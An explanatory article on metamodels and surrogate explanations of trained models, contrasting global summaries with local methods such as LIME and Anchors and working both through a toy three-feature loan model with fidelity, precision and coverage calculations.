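# Metamodels of trained models: explaining behaviour across a dataset, compared with explanations of single decisions

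## What it means to explain a trained model, and a small example

In machine learning, a metamodel is a second model that researchers fit to a trained model so that people can see how the trained model behaves. The trained model is called the source model and is usually written f. It takes an input x, such as the details on a loan application, and returns an output f(x), such as "approve". Engineers obtain f by collecting past inputs with the right answers and letting an algorithm adjust the numbers inside f until its outputs fit those answers. A large neural network holds billions of these numbers, and nobody can follow the calculation from x to f(x) by reading them. People therefore often call such models "black boxes", and the field of explainable machine learning tries to describe their behaviour in terms a person can understand.

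People want different things from an explanation of a model. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, remark that applicants who get a loan will probably never ask for a detailed explanation, while those who are refused would find the reasons useful. They also list banking as a field where the law requires a company to explain a refusal of credit. The refused applicant wants to know about one decision, whereas a risk manager at the bank or a regulator wants to know how the model sorts applicants in general and whether it treats some group oddly. The reasons for one refusal can be of almost no use in answering those broader questions, and a good summary of the model's general behaviour can still be wrong about an individual applicant.

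### A loan model with eight kinds of applicant

Suppose a bank's model uses three yes/no features: whether the applicant has a high income, has high debt, and is already a customer of the bank. It approves high-income applicants only if their debt is low, and low-income applicants only if they are existing customers.

The dataset, the set of cases on which somebody wants to understand the model, contains 1,000 applicants. Of the 500 with a high income, 450 have low debt and 50 have high debt. Of the 500 with a low income, 50 are existing customers and 450 are not. Half of each high-income group are existing customers, and half of each low-income group have low debt. Three yes/no features have eight possible combinations, so a table with eight rows describes f completely.

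| Income | Debt | Existing customer | Applicants | Output of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Yes | 225 | Approve |
| High | Low | No | 225 | Approve (applicant A) |
| High | High | Yes | 25 | Reject |
| High | High | No | 25 | Reject |
| Low | Low | Yes | 25 | Approve |
| Low | High | Yes | 25 | Approve (applicant B) |
| Low | Low | No | 225 | Reject |
| Low | High | No | 225 | Reject |

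The model approves 500 applicants and rejects 500. Applicant A has a high income and low debt and is not a customer. Applicant B has a low income and high debt and is a customer. The model approves both, for entirely different reasons.

Someone who could write down f like this would not need an explanation of it, but we use a known rule here because we can check any explanation against it. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanation tools, calls this a "white box check", which means running the explanation method on a transparent model, such as a decision tree, whose workings are already known.

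### One decision, or all of them

In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) call a model globally interpretable when a person can understand its whole logic and follow the reasoning to every possible outcome. It is locally interpretable when the person can understand only the reasons for one specific decision. *Fairwashing* (2019) turns this distinction into two tasks. In model explanation, the researcher has a black box and a set of cases, and looks for something readable, such as a decision tree, that approximates the black box across those cases. In outcome explanation, the researcher has a single case x instead of a set, and looks for a simple predictor that approximates the black box near x.

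A local explanation accounts for the source model's output on one input, while a global explanation has to hold over a whole dataset or input distribution. A correct local explanation is "high income with low debt" for applicant A and "low income, but an existing customer" for applicant B. A reader would not learn from these two explanations that the model rejects high-income applicants with high debt. The global explanation is the two-branch rule above.

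*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation of f at x as a pair consisting of a region R around x, where the explanation applies, and a simple classifier g that approximates f inside R. The local loss is the share of cases in R on which g and f give different outputs, and the local mass is the share of all cases that fall in R. For applicant A, R could be everyone with a high income and g the constant answer "approve". The local mass is then 500/1,000, or 0.5, and the local loss is 0.1 because the model rejects 50 of those 500. If R shrinks to applicants identical to A, the loss drops to zero and the mass to 0.225. If R grows to the whole dataset, the mass rises to 1 and the loss to 0.5.

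A region that contains only x gives a perfect local loss but no information beyond f(x). A region that covers every possible input requires g to replace f altogether, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg observe that one might then as well use g. A global metamodel also covers every input, but its builders accept some loss so that people can read it. The smaller the region, the fewer observed cases fall inside it, and the harder it is for an outsider to test whether the explanation is true. Two well-known local methods fit the definition. LIME fits a simple linear model around one input, and Anchors searches for an if-then rule that keeps the output the same. Methods that use Shapley values, a device from game theory, to divide credit for an output among the features do not fit the definition, because it is unclear what region they refer to.

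Local explanations are attractive partly because they can be shorter. A set of features is sufficient for a case if holding those features fixed keeps the output fixed, whatever values the other features take. Income and debt are sufficient for applicant A. No two features are sufficient for the model as a whole, because each of the three affects the output for some applicants. But short local explanations need not be unique, so two analysts can correctly give the same applicant different reasons. For a high-income customer with low debt, income and debt are sufficient for approval, but so are debt and customer status, because an existing customer with low debt gets the loan at either income level. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves a general version of this. Under its formal definitions, the global sufficient explanation is unique, while the number of local ones can be exponentially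 large.

"Global" also has a weaker sense. *Global Model-Agnostic Methods*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, defines global methods as those that describe a model's average behaviour. Averages are easy to misread. In the loan data, f approves 275 of the 300 existing customers (92%) and 225 of the 700 others (32%), which makes customer status seem very important. But among the 500 high-income applicants, f approves 90% of customers and 90% of others, so customer status makes no difference. Among the 500 low-income applicants, f approves all 50 customers and none of the 450 others, so customer status fully determines the decision. The two overall approval rates combine these income groups, so neither pattern can be recovered from them.

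The same danger applies to metamodels. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate, which is fitted to match the source model across the whole domain, can smooth away distinct regimes, and the loan model has two. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) goes further, saying that a global explanation is often impossible for complex, deep black-box models. That is plausible for a complete account of the mechanism. Metamodels offer only approximate accounts, and the claim is less obviously true of these when their error is measured.

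### Where the word "metamodel" comes from

The term "metamodel" is older than its use in machine learning. Barton (2022), in *Tutorial*, an introduction to metamodelling for simulation, credits both the term and the concept to Robert Blanning, who published on them in 1974 and 1975, and the spread of the term to Jack Kleijnen. Both men worked on computer simulations of things like queues and inventories. These simulations can be slow, and a planner may want results for far more conditions than there is time to run. The planner can instead run the simulation at a few settings, fit a formula that is quick to compute to the results, and use the formula from then on. Kleijnen's 1975 note, *A Comment on Blanning's "Metamodel for Sensitivity Analysis"*, proposed using linear regression to measure how strongly an output, such as mean waiting time, responds to an input, such as the number of service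 stations.

Barton's example is a queue with one server, at which one customer arrives per unit of time on average. He runs three simulations of 5,000 customers at each of six mean service times between 0.7 and 0.95, and fits a straight line to the average waiting times. The line is −44.19 + 61.42x, where x is the mean service time. It is easy to read, but at x = 0.7 it gives a waiting time of about −1.2, which is impossible. A quadratic curve fits better. A cubic is closer still to the simulated points overall, but it doesn't rise steadily, although longer service must mean longer waits. This small example shows most of the difficulties of metamodels. The formula is simple because it leaves something out, and it can fail badly in one part of the range while looking acceptable over the whole.

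*Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2019) extended the term "metamodel" from simulations to trained models. Its metamodel g is "a model of a model", a compact mathematical expression that approximates f. In the paper's example, a one-line formula in age and blood pressure approximates a neural network that predicts cardiovascular risk from the same two variables. Simulation engineers need a metamodel that runs quickly, and it doesn't have to be readable, so Barton's tutorial includes neural networks as one option. A trained model usually runs quickly already, so people build a metamodel of it to understand it, and for that they need one they can read.

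To fit g, a researcher must also decide where it should match f. Alaa and van der Schaar minimise the squared difference between g and f over the entire space of possible inputs, weighting all inputs equally. For the loan model, this would give a row with 25 applicants the same weight as a row with 225, whereas fitting g to the 1,000 applicants gives the larger row nine times the weight. The query distribution is the distribution of inputs on which a researcher runs f to collect outputs. Two metamodels of the same f can differ solely because their query distributions differ.

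Researchers most often model the outputs of f, and a metamodel of outputs is also called a surrogate. *An Investigation of Interpretability Techniques for Deep Learning in Predictive Process Analytics* (Moreira, Sindhgatta and colleagues, 2020) uses "surrogate model" and "metamodel" interchangeably, and treats LIME as a surrogate with a local scope. Researchers can also model the mistakes of f by comparing its outputs with the true answers and training an assessor, a metamodel that predicts on which inputs f will succeed. Or they can work with the weights of f, the numbers fixed by training, or its activations, the numbers a neural network computes while it processes an input. For example, *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes readings from the activations of language models that classify text, names each reading with a word, and fits short rules that combine the readings to reproduce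 the classifier's outputs.

Two other uses of "meta" have little to do with the metamodels discussed here. In software engineering, a metamodel specifies the elements and rules from which people may build models, much as a grammar specifies a language. Meta-learning, or learning how to learn, trains a system on many tasks so that it can pick up a new one from few examples. A metamodel in the sense used here describes the trained model f without changing it.

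### Fidelity and accuracy

A description can be wrong, so it needs a score. Guidotti and colleagues separate two. Accuracy is the extent to which a model correctly predicts cases it has not seen. Fidelity is the extent to which an interpretable model imitates the black box, with the black box's outputs in the place of the right answers. For yes/no outputs both are simple shares:

- fidelity of g = number of cases where g(x) = f(x), divided by the number of cases
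- accuracy of g = number of cases where g(x) equals the true answer, divided by the number of cases

The crude metamodel "approve everyone with low debt" matches f on all 500 high-income applicants. It also matches f on 250 of the 500 low-income applicants (the 25 customers with low debt and the 225 non-customers with high debt). Its fidelity is therefore 750/1,000, or 75%, which anyone who can run f can measure. Its accuracy is unknown because the table doesn't record who would have repaid.

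Each score only loosely limits the other. Suppose f is right about 900 of the 1,000 applicants. The low-debt rule disagrees with f on 250 of them, and where two yes/no answers disagree, exactly one is right. Since f is wrong about only 100 applicants, the rule can be right in at most 100 of those disagreements, and possibly in none. The rule's accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 65% to 85%.

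The gap also appears in practice. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numerical quantities. Some surrogates had high fidelity, meaning that their predictions closely matched the network's, but still lost the accuracy the network had gained over simpler models. In several cases they predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data, which would have been a better summary of how the world works.

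An explanation of f, by contrast, should also reproduce f's mistakes. As Maratea and Ferone (2021) point out in *Pitfalls of Local Explainability in Complex Black-Box Models*, the explaining model describes the black box, not the problem that the black box was built to solve. The cases that f gets wrong are therefore a hard test, because predicting the correct answer there means failing to match f. Gao and colleagues ran such a test over six yes/no tasks. Their rules with 16 variables matched the source classifier on 88.8% of cases on average, but on only 66.2% of the 281 test cases where the classifier contradicted the dataset's labels. Rules built the same way from the literal words of the text matched it on 50.9% of those 281 cases. Much of the 88.8% agreement must come from cases that are easy to classify.

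Some authors use "fidelity" in a stronger sense. In *Evaluating Explainability* it means agreement with the mechanisms that the model used to reach its output, which matching outputs do not establish. For example, a second loan program could contain the two rules of f and a third: approve any existing customer with low debt. The extra rule changes no decisions, because f already approves all such applicants whatever their income, so the two programs agree on all eight rows of the table. Measured by outputs, a metamodel with 100% fidelity to one program has 100% fidelity to the other. No number of test applications could distinguish the programs, so anyone who wanted to know which one the bank was running would have to inspect its code.

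## Explaining one decision: LIME and Anchors

LIME and Anchors both explain a single output by running the source model on perturbations (altered copies of the input) and comparing the outputs. Neither method uses the model's internals. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of feature-scoring methods, places LIME's local linear model and Anchors' local rule at opposite ends of the range of local surrogates.

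### How LIME builds an explanation

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME). "Model-agnostic" means that the method works on any source model a researcher can run.

LIME first rewrites the input x as a list of ones and zeros that a person can read, called the interpretable representation x′. The model's own features may be hard to read, since a text classifier, for example, may turn each word into hundreds of numbers. For a text, each entry of x′ records whether a certain word is present. For an image, each entry records whether a patch of similar neighbouring pixels (a "superpixel") is visible or greyed out. For a table, each entry records whether a feature falls in the same category or range as it does for x.

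LIME then perturbs the input by switching some of the ones in x′ to zeros at random. It turns the resulting list, z′, back into an input z, such as the original text with some words deleted, then runs f on z and records the output. If f is a classifier, LIME explains one class at a time, and f(z) is either the probability of that class or a 1 or 0 for whether f predicts it.

Perturbations that resemble x should count for more, so LIME weights each one by its proximity:

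π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is a distance and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. A small σ makes the weight drop quickly as z moves away from x. LIME then chooses the explanation g from a family G of simple models:

explanation of x = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

"Argmin" means the g that makes the sum as small as possible. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models for G and the weighted squared error for L:

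L(f, g, π_x) = sum over all perturbations of π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

LIME sets Ω to zero if g uses at most K features and to infinity otherwise, which limits each explanation to K entries. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to exactly zero. It then refits the weights of those K features by ordinary least squares.

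A LIME explanation can reveal a problem that a model's accuracy does not show. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. For one post, LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

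They also tested LIME on models for which they knew which words each prediction used. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction depended on more than ten words, then counted how many of those words LIME recovered. It recovered over 90% on average, for both kinds of model and on both datasets. This is good evidence that LIME finds the features that matter, at least for models this simple, but the test did not check whether LIME weighted those features correctly.

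### The weights for applicants A and B

The loan model has three yes/no features and so only eight possible perturbations, which means LIME can be worked out without random sampling. Here, 1 stands for "approve" and 0 for "reject", and the proximity weight halves with each feature that differs from applicant A's.

| Income | Debt | Existing customer | Features altered | Weight | Output of f | Fitted g |
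|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | No | 0 (applicant A) | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| High | Low | Yes | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.11 |
| High | High | No | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Low | Low | No | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.44 |
| High | High | Yes | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Low | Low | Yes | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Low | High | No | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | −0.22 |
| Low | High | Yes | 3 (applicant B) | 1/8 | 1 | 0.11 |

The weighted least-squares fit is

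g = −0.22 + 0.67 (low debt) + 0.33 (high income) + 0.33 (existing customer)

where each bracket is 1 if the description is true and 0 if not. Each weight is a difference between two weighted averages. Among the copies with low debt, f approves 78% by weight, and among those with high debt 11%, a difference of 0.67. For income the two figures are 67% and 33%, and for customer status 78% and 44%.

The weights for debt and income are reasonable, since A was approved for having both a high income and low debt. The weight for customer status is misleading. A is not a customer, so LIME would display "not an existing customer" as counting against approval by 0.33. But customer status doesn't affect f's output when income is high, so A would be approved either way. The 0.33 comes entirely from the copies of A with a low income.

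A linear model can reproduce nearly all of the decisions and still give a wrong explanation of why one applicant was approved, so checking its outputs would hardly reveal the problem. If g above 0.5 counts as "approve", g matches f on seven of the eight rows. It differs only on applicant B's row, which holds 25 of the 1,000 applicants, so its fidelity on the dataset is 97.5%.

The same calculation for applicant B gives +0.67 for being an existing customer, +0.33 for low debt and −0.33 for high income, so the income weight has changed sign. The negative weight is correct for B, who has high debt and would be rejected with a high income. But a reader who saw only A's explanation would expect a higher income to help B too, and cannot tell from that explanation how far from A it still applies.

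### The width changes the explanation

Halving the weight for each altered feature was an arbitrary choice. If the weight falls to a tenth instead, the linear fit's weights for A become 0.91 for low debt, 0.82 for high income and 0.09 for existing customers. For the same model and applicant, income now matters nearly as much as debt, and customer status hardly matters. The table adds two wider neighbourhoods. R² is the share of the weighted variation in f that the linear fit reproduces, so 1 is a perfect fit.

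| Weight multiplied by, per altered feature | Low debt | High income | Existing customer | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last row, every copy counts equally, and income has no weight in the explanation. The model approves two of the four high-income combinations and two of the four low-income ones, so income makes no difference on average, even though it determines which of the rule's two branches applies.

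LIME's default settings are closer to the bottom of this table than to the top. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the version of LIME for tables, in which a copy's weight depends only on how many of its features fall outside the range or category they have in x. Each such feature multiplies the weight by exp(−1/(2ν²)), where ν is the width. Halving the weight corresponds to a ν of about 0.85, and dividing it by ten to about 0.47. They give the default ν as √(0.75d) for d features, while Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, give it as 0.75√d. For three features, the first formula gives a width of 1.5 and a multiplier of 0.80, and the second gives 1.3 and 0.74. With either multiplier, a default explanation of applicant A that used all eight copies would rank income last. Shrestha and colleagues remark that a width this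 large can't be regarded as truly local.

LIME can also give an important feature zero weight at a width that looks ordinary. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved this for a simplified version of LIME and demonstrated it on the function f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features that f does not use. At width ν = 1, LIME gave the first feature a weight of about 11.4 and the second about −4.1, although f depends on both equally strongly. At ν = 0.53, the second weight was zero but the first was not. They concluded that readers shouldn't take the size of the weights too seriously, and said that there was still no well-founded way to choose the width.

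For applicant A, a narrower width gives a better explanation, but narrowing it stops working when there are many features. With 30 yes/no features there are about a billion combinations, and only 31 of them differ from x in at most one feature. A random sample of a few thousand would almost certainly contain none of these, so a narrow width would give nearly all of the perturbations a negligible weight. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that in the extreme case, only copies that match x on every interpretable feature affect the fit, which is then a constant.

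### Unrealistic copies and variation between runs

Some of the eight copies of applicant A are unusual. Half of the copies with a high income have high debt, compared with only 10% of the high-income applicants in the dataset. LIME for tables produces unusual combinations from real data in a similar way. By default it divides each numerical feature into four ranges, each containing a quarter of the data. To make a perturbation, it draws a range for every feature at random and then a value within that range. Garreau and von Luxburg stress that it draws the features independently, so even a strong correlation in the data is missing from the perturbations. Part of the explanation may therefore describe how f behaves on combinations that never occur.

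Because of the division into ranges, two inputs also get the same explanation, apart from random noise, if they fall in the same range on every feature. If a boundary separates them, their explanations can be completely different, however close the inputs are.

Random sampling also makes LIME's explanations vary between runs. Suppose a bank limits explanations to K = 2 features and keeps the halving weights. For applicant A, low debt always ranks first, but income and customer status tie exactly for second place. In a random sample of perturbations, one of the two will come out slightly ahead by chance. Some runs would then give the true reason, "low debt and high income", while others would wrongly give "low debt and not an existing customer".

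Using more perturbations reduces the noise in LIME's weights but not their bias. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that for large samples the weights settle near fixed values, for which they give a formula, and that features f never uses get a weight of zero. The default sample is 5,000 perturbations. In the loan example, the fixed value for customer status is 0.33, and a larger sample would only make LIME return this value more consistently.

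Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) found a further source of randomness in LIME for tables. LIME first samples ranges, such as "income in the top quarter", but f needs an actual income, so LIME makes up a number within the range, and this number differs from run to run. *bLIMEy* proposes sampling actual values first and then sorting them into ranges, which removes the need to make up values, provided that the sampling stays close to x. The only way to get exactly the same explanation every time is to fix the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws, but this does not make the explanation more likely to be right.

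Sokol and colleagues' *bLIMEy* ("build LIME yourself") splits LIME into three modules that a user can replace separately: the interpretable representation, the sampling of perturbations, and the simple model fitted to them. On their account, LIME is one arrangement among many, and a criticism of LIME may apply to only one module. For instance, the 0.33 for customer status comes partly from the width and partly from the straight-line fit.

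### Replacing the linear fit

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged from the start that if f is highly non-linear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring the fit on the perturbations and showing it to the user. They also noted that a given representation cannot explain every behaviour. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of visible and hidden patches can express the reason. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME's many variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) still count fidelity among the method's main problems, along with stability and fit to particular domains.

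A decision tree can express rules that a linear model cannot. For the loan model, a tree that splits first on income and then on debt or customer status reproduces f exactly at any width. *bLIMEy* illustrates the same point with "two moons", an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. Around one point, the linear surrogate gave a weight of −1.10 to the horizontal position and 0.69 to the vertical, and put part of one crescent on the wrong side. A tree followed the boundary much more closely and gave readable conditions, for example that a point belongs to the blue class if its horizontal position is at most 0.265 or its vertical position is above 0.609.

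Ordinary trees split the data at hard thresholds, so a tiny change in an input can move it to a different branch. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) introduces NDT-LIME, which fits an ordinary tree to the perturbations, converts it into a small neural network with the same structure but gradual splits, and then tunes the network to match f more closely. The paper compares NDT-LIME with a linear surrogate and an ordinary tree on eight datasets, using a neural network with four hidden layers as the source model. Fidelity in its table is R² on perturbations around each input. Stability is the average similarity between explanations of the same input from repeated runs, where 1 means that the features always have the same relative weights.

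| Dataset | Fidelity, linear | Fidelity, tree | Fidelity, neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.994 | 0.943 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.984 | 0.931 |
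| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The linear surrogate fits poorly on five of the eight datasets, where it reproduces less than 55% of the variation in the network's output. On Digits it reproduces less than a quarter. The neural tree fits best on seven datasets, with an average score of 0.75 against 0.51 for the linear surrogate. However, the linear surrogate fits clearly better on Ames Housing, so a more flexible model doesn't always fit better.

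The linear surrogate was also the more stable of the two on every dataset, with the biggest gap on Digits. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that the other surrogate isn't worse for varying more, and that more variation could even raise the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That is hard to accept for a user who runs the tool once and doesn't know whether the explanation is one of the good ones. But they are right that stability alone doesn't make a surrogate better. On California Housing, the linear surrogate is almost perfectly stable but has an R² of 0.297, so it repeats nearly the same poor explanation each time.

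Shrestha and colleagues changed both the surrogate and the sampling. Their method, HF-LIME, draws perturbations from a ball around x instead of drawing them widely and giving the distant ones low weights. It then fits a spline model, which joins straight pieces at bends so that a feature's effect can change along its range. They tested it on five datasets, three kinds of source model and six widths. For each test, they measured the root-mean-square error between the surrogate's output and the predicted probability on 50,000 fresh points near x. HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's on average.

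Much of that improvement seems to come from the sampling. LEMON, an earlier method that samples from the same kind of ball but keeps the linear fit, had an error 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's error was 32% lower than LEMON's. HF-LIME did not always have the lowest error. For a neural network on the Breast Cancer data at LIME's default width, the errors were 0.985 for LIME, 0.287 for HF-LIME and 0.228 for LEMON. LIME's error there is very large for a quantity between 0 and 1, and it is possible only because a linear surrogate can predict probabilities far outside that range.

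These experiments measure how well the surrogate imitates f, not whether people understand the result. Shrestha and colleagues say that a spline model is about as interpretable as a linear one, but its reader has to interpret several terms for one feature, each applying only on one side of a bend. LIME's list of weights was kept short to make it readable, and some of the gain in fidelity comes from dropping that limit.

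### How Anchors finds a rule

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who designed LIME, proposed a different solution two years later in *Anchors* (2018). Readers of a LIME explanation cannot tell where it applies, a weakness that the flipped income weight also shows. In the paper's example, a neural network judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight. A reader might conclude that "not" is a good sign in general, which is wrong for "not good". Anchors instead gives the rule that if "not" and "bad" both appear, the output is "positive". The rule makes no prediction for a sentence that lacks either word.

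An anchor is a sufficient condition for the output, with a small allowance for exceptions. Let R be a rule, meaning a set of conditions that are all true of x. Let D be the perturbation distribution, the distribution from which the method draws altered inputs z. Two numbers describe the rule:

- prec(R) = the probability that f(z) = f(x), for z drawn from D among the inputs that satisfy R
- cov(R) = the probability that an input drawn from D satisfies R

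Under Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's definition of a local explanation, R is the region, and the simple classifier gives the same output everywhere in it. Precision is one minus the local loss, and coverage is the local mass. Anchors searches for the rule with the greatest coverage among those with a precision of at least τ, usually 0.95.

For the loan model, D can be the 1,000 applicants in the dataset. Precision is then the share of applicants satisfying the rule who get the same output as the applicant whose decision is being explained.

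| Rule | Applicants covered | Same output | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *For applicant A (approved)* | | | | |
| High income | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Low debt | 700 | 475 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Not an existing customer | 700 | 225 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| High income and low debt | 450 | 450 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| High income and not an existing customer | 250 | 225 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| *For applicant B (approved)* | | | | |
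| Existing customer | 300 | 275 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Low income | 500 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| High debt | 300 | 25 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Low income and existing customer | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| High debt and existing customer | 50 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

With τ = 0.95, no single condition is precise enough for either applicant. The anchor for A is "high income and low debt", which has a coverage of 0.45, and the anchor for B is "low income and existing customer", which has a coverage of 0.05. Both have a precision of 1.00, and they match the model's two branches exactly. If τ were 0.85, the method would stop at "high income" for A and "existing customer" for B. These rules are shorter and cover more people, but they also cover high-income applicants whom the model rejects for their debt.

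A low threshold can also produce rules that contradict each other. Suppose a rejected applicant has a high income and high debt and is not a customer. The rule "high debt" has a precision of 0.92 for rejection, so it would be this person's anchor at τ = 0.85. But applicant B also has high debt, and B's anchor at that threshold is "existing customer", which predicts approval. Ribeiro and colleagues expect such conflicts to be rare at high precision, and suggest raising the threshold when they occur.

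### Sampling and search

In the loan example anyone can count the applicants. With a real source model, the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features, and finding the exact precision of just one of them could take an impractical number of runs of f. Anchors therefore estimates precision from samples and asks only for high confidence. Formally, it solves

maximise cov(R), subject to P(prec(R) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

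where δ is the accepted risk of error, 0.05 in the original experiments. The rule "high income and low debt" has no exceptions, so every sampled applicant who satisfies it gets the same output as A. If the rule's true precision were below 0.95, the chance of 59 matches in a row would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. About 60 runs of f are thus enough to accept a perfect rule, if one checks a single rule once. Rejecting "high income", whose precision of 0.90 is close to the threshold, takes more evidence, roughly 145 runs by a standard bound. The actual algorithm needs somewhat larger numbers because it compares many rules and checks them repeatedly.

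To avoid wasting runs of f on bad candidate rules, Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines with unknown payouts in as few plays as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine. A play draws one perturbation that satisfies the rule and runs f on it, and it counts as a win if the output is the same as for x. The algorithm, KL-LUCB, keeps upper and lower confidence bounds on each rule's precision. At each step it samples from the rule with the highest estimated precision and from whichever other rule has the highest upper bound. It stops when the second rule can no longer be more precise than the first by more than a tolerance ε.

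The search for rules starts with the empty rule, which every input satisfies, and forms candidates by adding one condition at a time. *MAnchors* (2025), which proposes speeding up the method by reusing earlier rules, describes the rule as gradually changing from a general explanation into a specific one, with precision rising and coverage falling.

Keeping only the best rule at each step can lead to a poor result. For example, for an existing customer with a high income and low debt, the most precise single condition is "existing customer" at 0.92, just ahead of "high income" at 0.90. A search that keeps only "existing customer" will then add "low debt" and return "existing customer and low debt", which has perfect precision and a coverage of 0.25. But "high income and low debt" is just as precise and has a coverage of 0.45. To find such rules, Anchors uses beam search, which keeps the best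 B candidates at each step (ten in the original experiments). When a rule passes the threshold, Anchors compares its coverage with that of the best anchor so far. It can also discard any candidate with lower coverage than the best anchor, because adding conditions never increases coverage.

Even so, the Anchors search is slow compared with reading rules off an already fitted surrogate. *ReasonX* (2026) presents a tool that derives its rules from a surrogate decision tree, and compares it with Anchors on 100 test cases per setting. The tool was 10 to 100 times faster, and its rules had higher precision and coverage on average, but Anchors produced shorter rules. Raising the required confidence made the Anchors rules longer and less general, as it does for A and B.

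### What the precision of a rule depends on

A precision of 0.95 holds only for the perturbation distribution that produced it. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues say they fix the features named in the rule and sample the rest of the row as a whole from a dataset. The loan calculation did this by drawing only from applicants who satisfy the rule. A program could instead draw from all 1,000 applicants and overwrite the features named in the rule. For "high income", this would give 500 low-income applicants a high income without changing their debts. Only 700 of the 1,000 would then have low debt, and precision would fall from 0.90 to 0.70. For applicant B, the precision of "existing customer" would rise from 0.92 to exactly 0.95, the threshold.

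The perturbations also explain why LIME and Anchors disagree about applicant A. With the halving weights, LIME ranks low debt well above high income, but in Anchors high income has the higher precision. If Anchors drew the eight combinations with equal probability, "low debt" would have a precision of 0.75 and "high income" 0.50, which would match LIME's order. High income looks like a strong condition in the dataset mainly because few high-income applicants have high debt.

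For text and images the choice is harder, because a program has to invent the altered inputs. Anchors replaces words outside the rule with similar words of the same grammatical type, which gives fairly natural sentences. The version in Alibi, an open-source library, can also use a language model to do this (Alibi's *Anchors*). For images, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the patches named in the rule and lay another picture over the rest. In their example, an image network still labelled a dog "beagle" when it had no legs or was underwater. They admit that these images are bizarre. The test shows what the network doesn't need to produce that label, but a rule's precision on such images may be a poor guide to its precision on ordinary photographs.

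The guarantee held fairly well on real tabular data. Ribeiro and colleagues computed anchors for three kinds of source model on three datasets, about income, reoffending and loans, and applied them to test cases not used in the search. The average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%. It fell slightly below the 95% target in two of the nine combinations, both on the reoffending data. When they applied LIME's linear models to the same test cases, regardless of distance from the case being explained, precision was between 65.7% and 81.0%. This comparison puts LIME at a disadvantage because its explanations are meant only for nearby cases, but LIME doesn't specify which cases are near enough.

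High precision often came with low coverage. Depending on the dataset and the model, the average anchor applied to between 1.1% and 28.6% of the test cases, with the lowest figure for a neural network on the reoffending data. On the loan data, some rules were short and broad, such as one that predicted a bad loan whenever the applicant's FICO score, a common American credit score, was 649 or less.

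Rules are longest for inputs near the boundary between two outputs. One person in the income dataset had an estimated probability of 0.57 of earning more than $50,000, and almost any change to their details reversed the prediction. The anchor needed nine conditions out of twelve features, including country, race, age range and occupation. The rule is correct, but it applies to hardly anyone else and shows only that the case was close. When one output is very common, a rule can have no conditions. If a bank's model approved 97% of all applicants, the empty rule would have a precision of 0.97 and would be the anchor for every approved applicant. The Alibi manual warns of both cases, and of a third in which numerical features are divided into ranges too coarse for any rule to reach the precision threshold. The library then returns a rule that falls below the threshold, so a user has to check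 the reported precision before relying on it.

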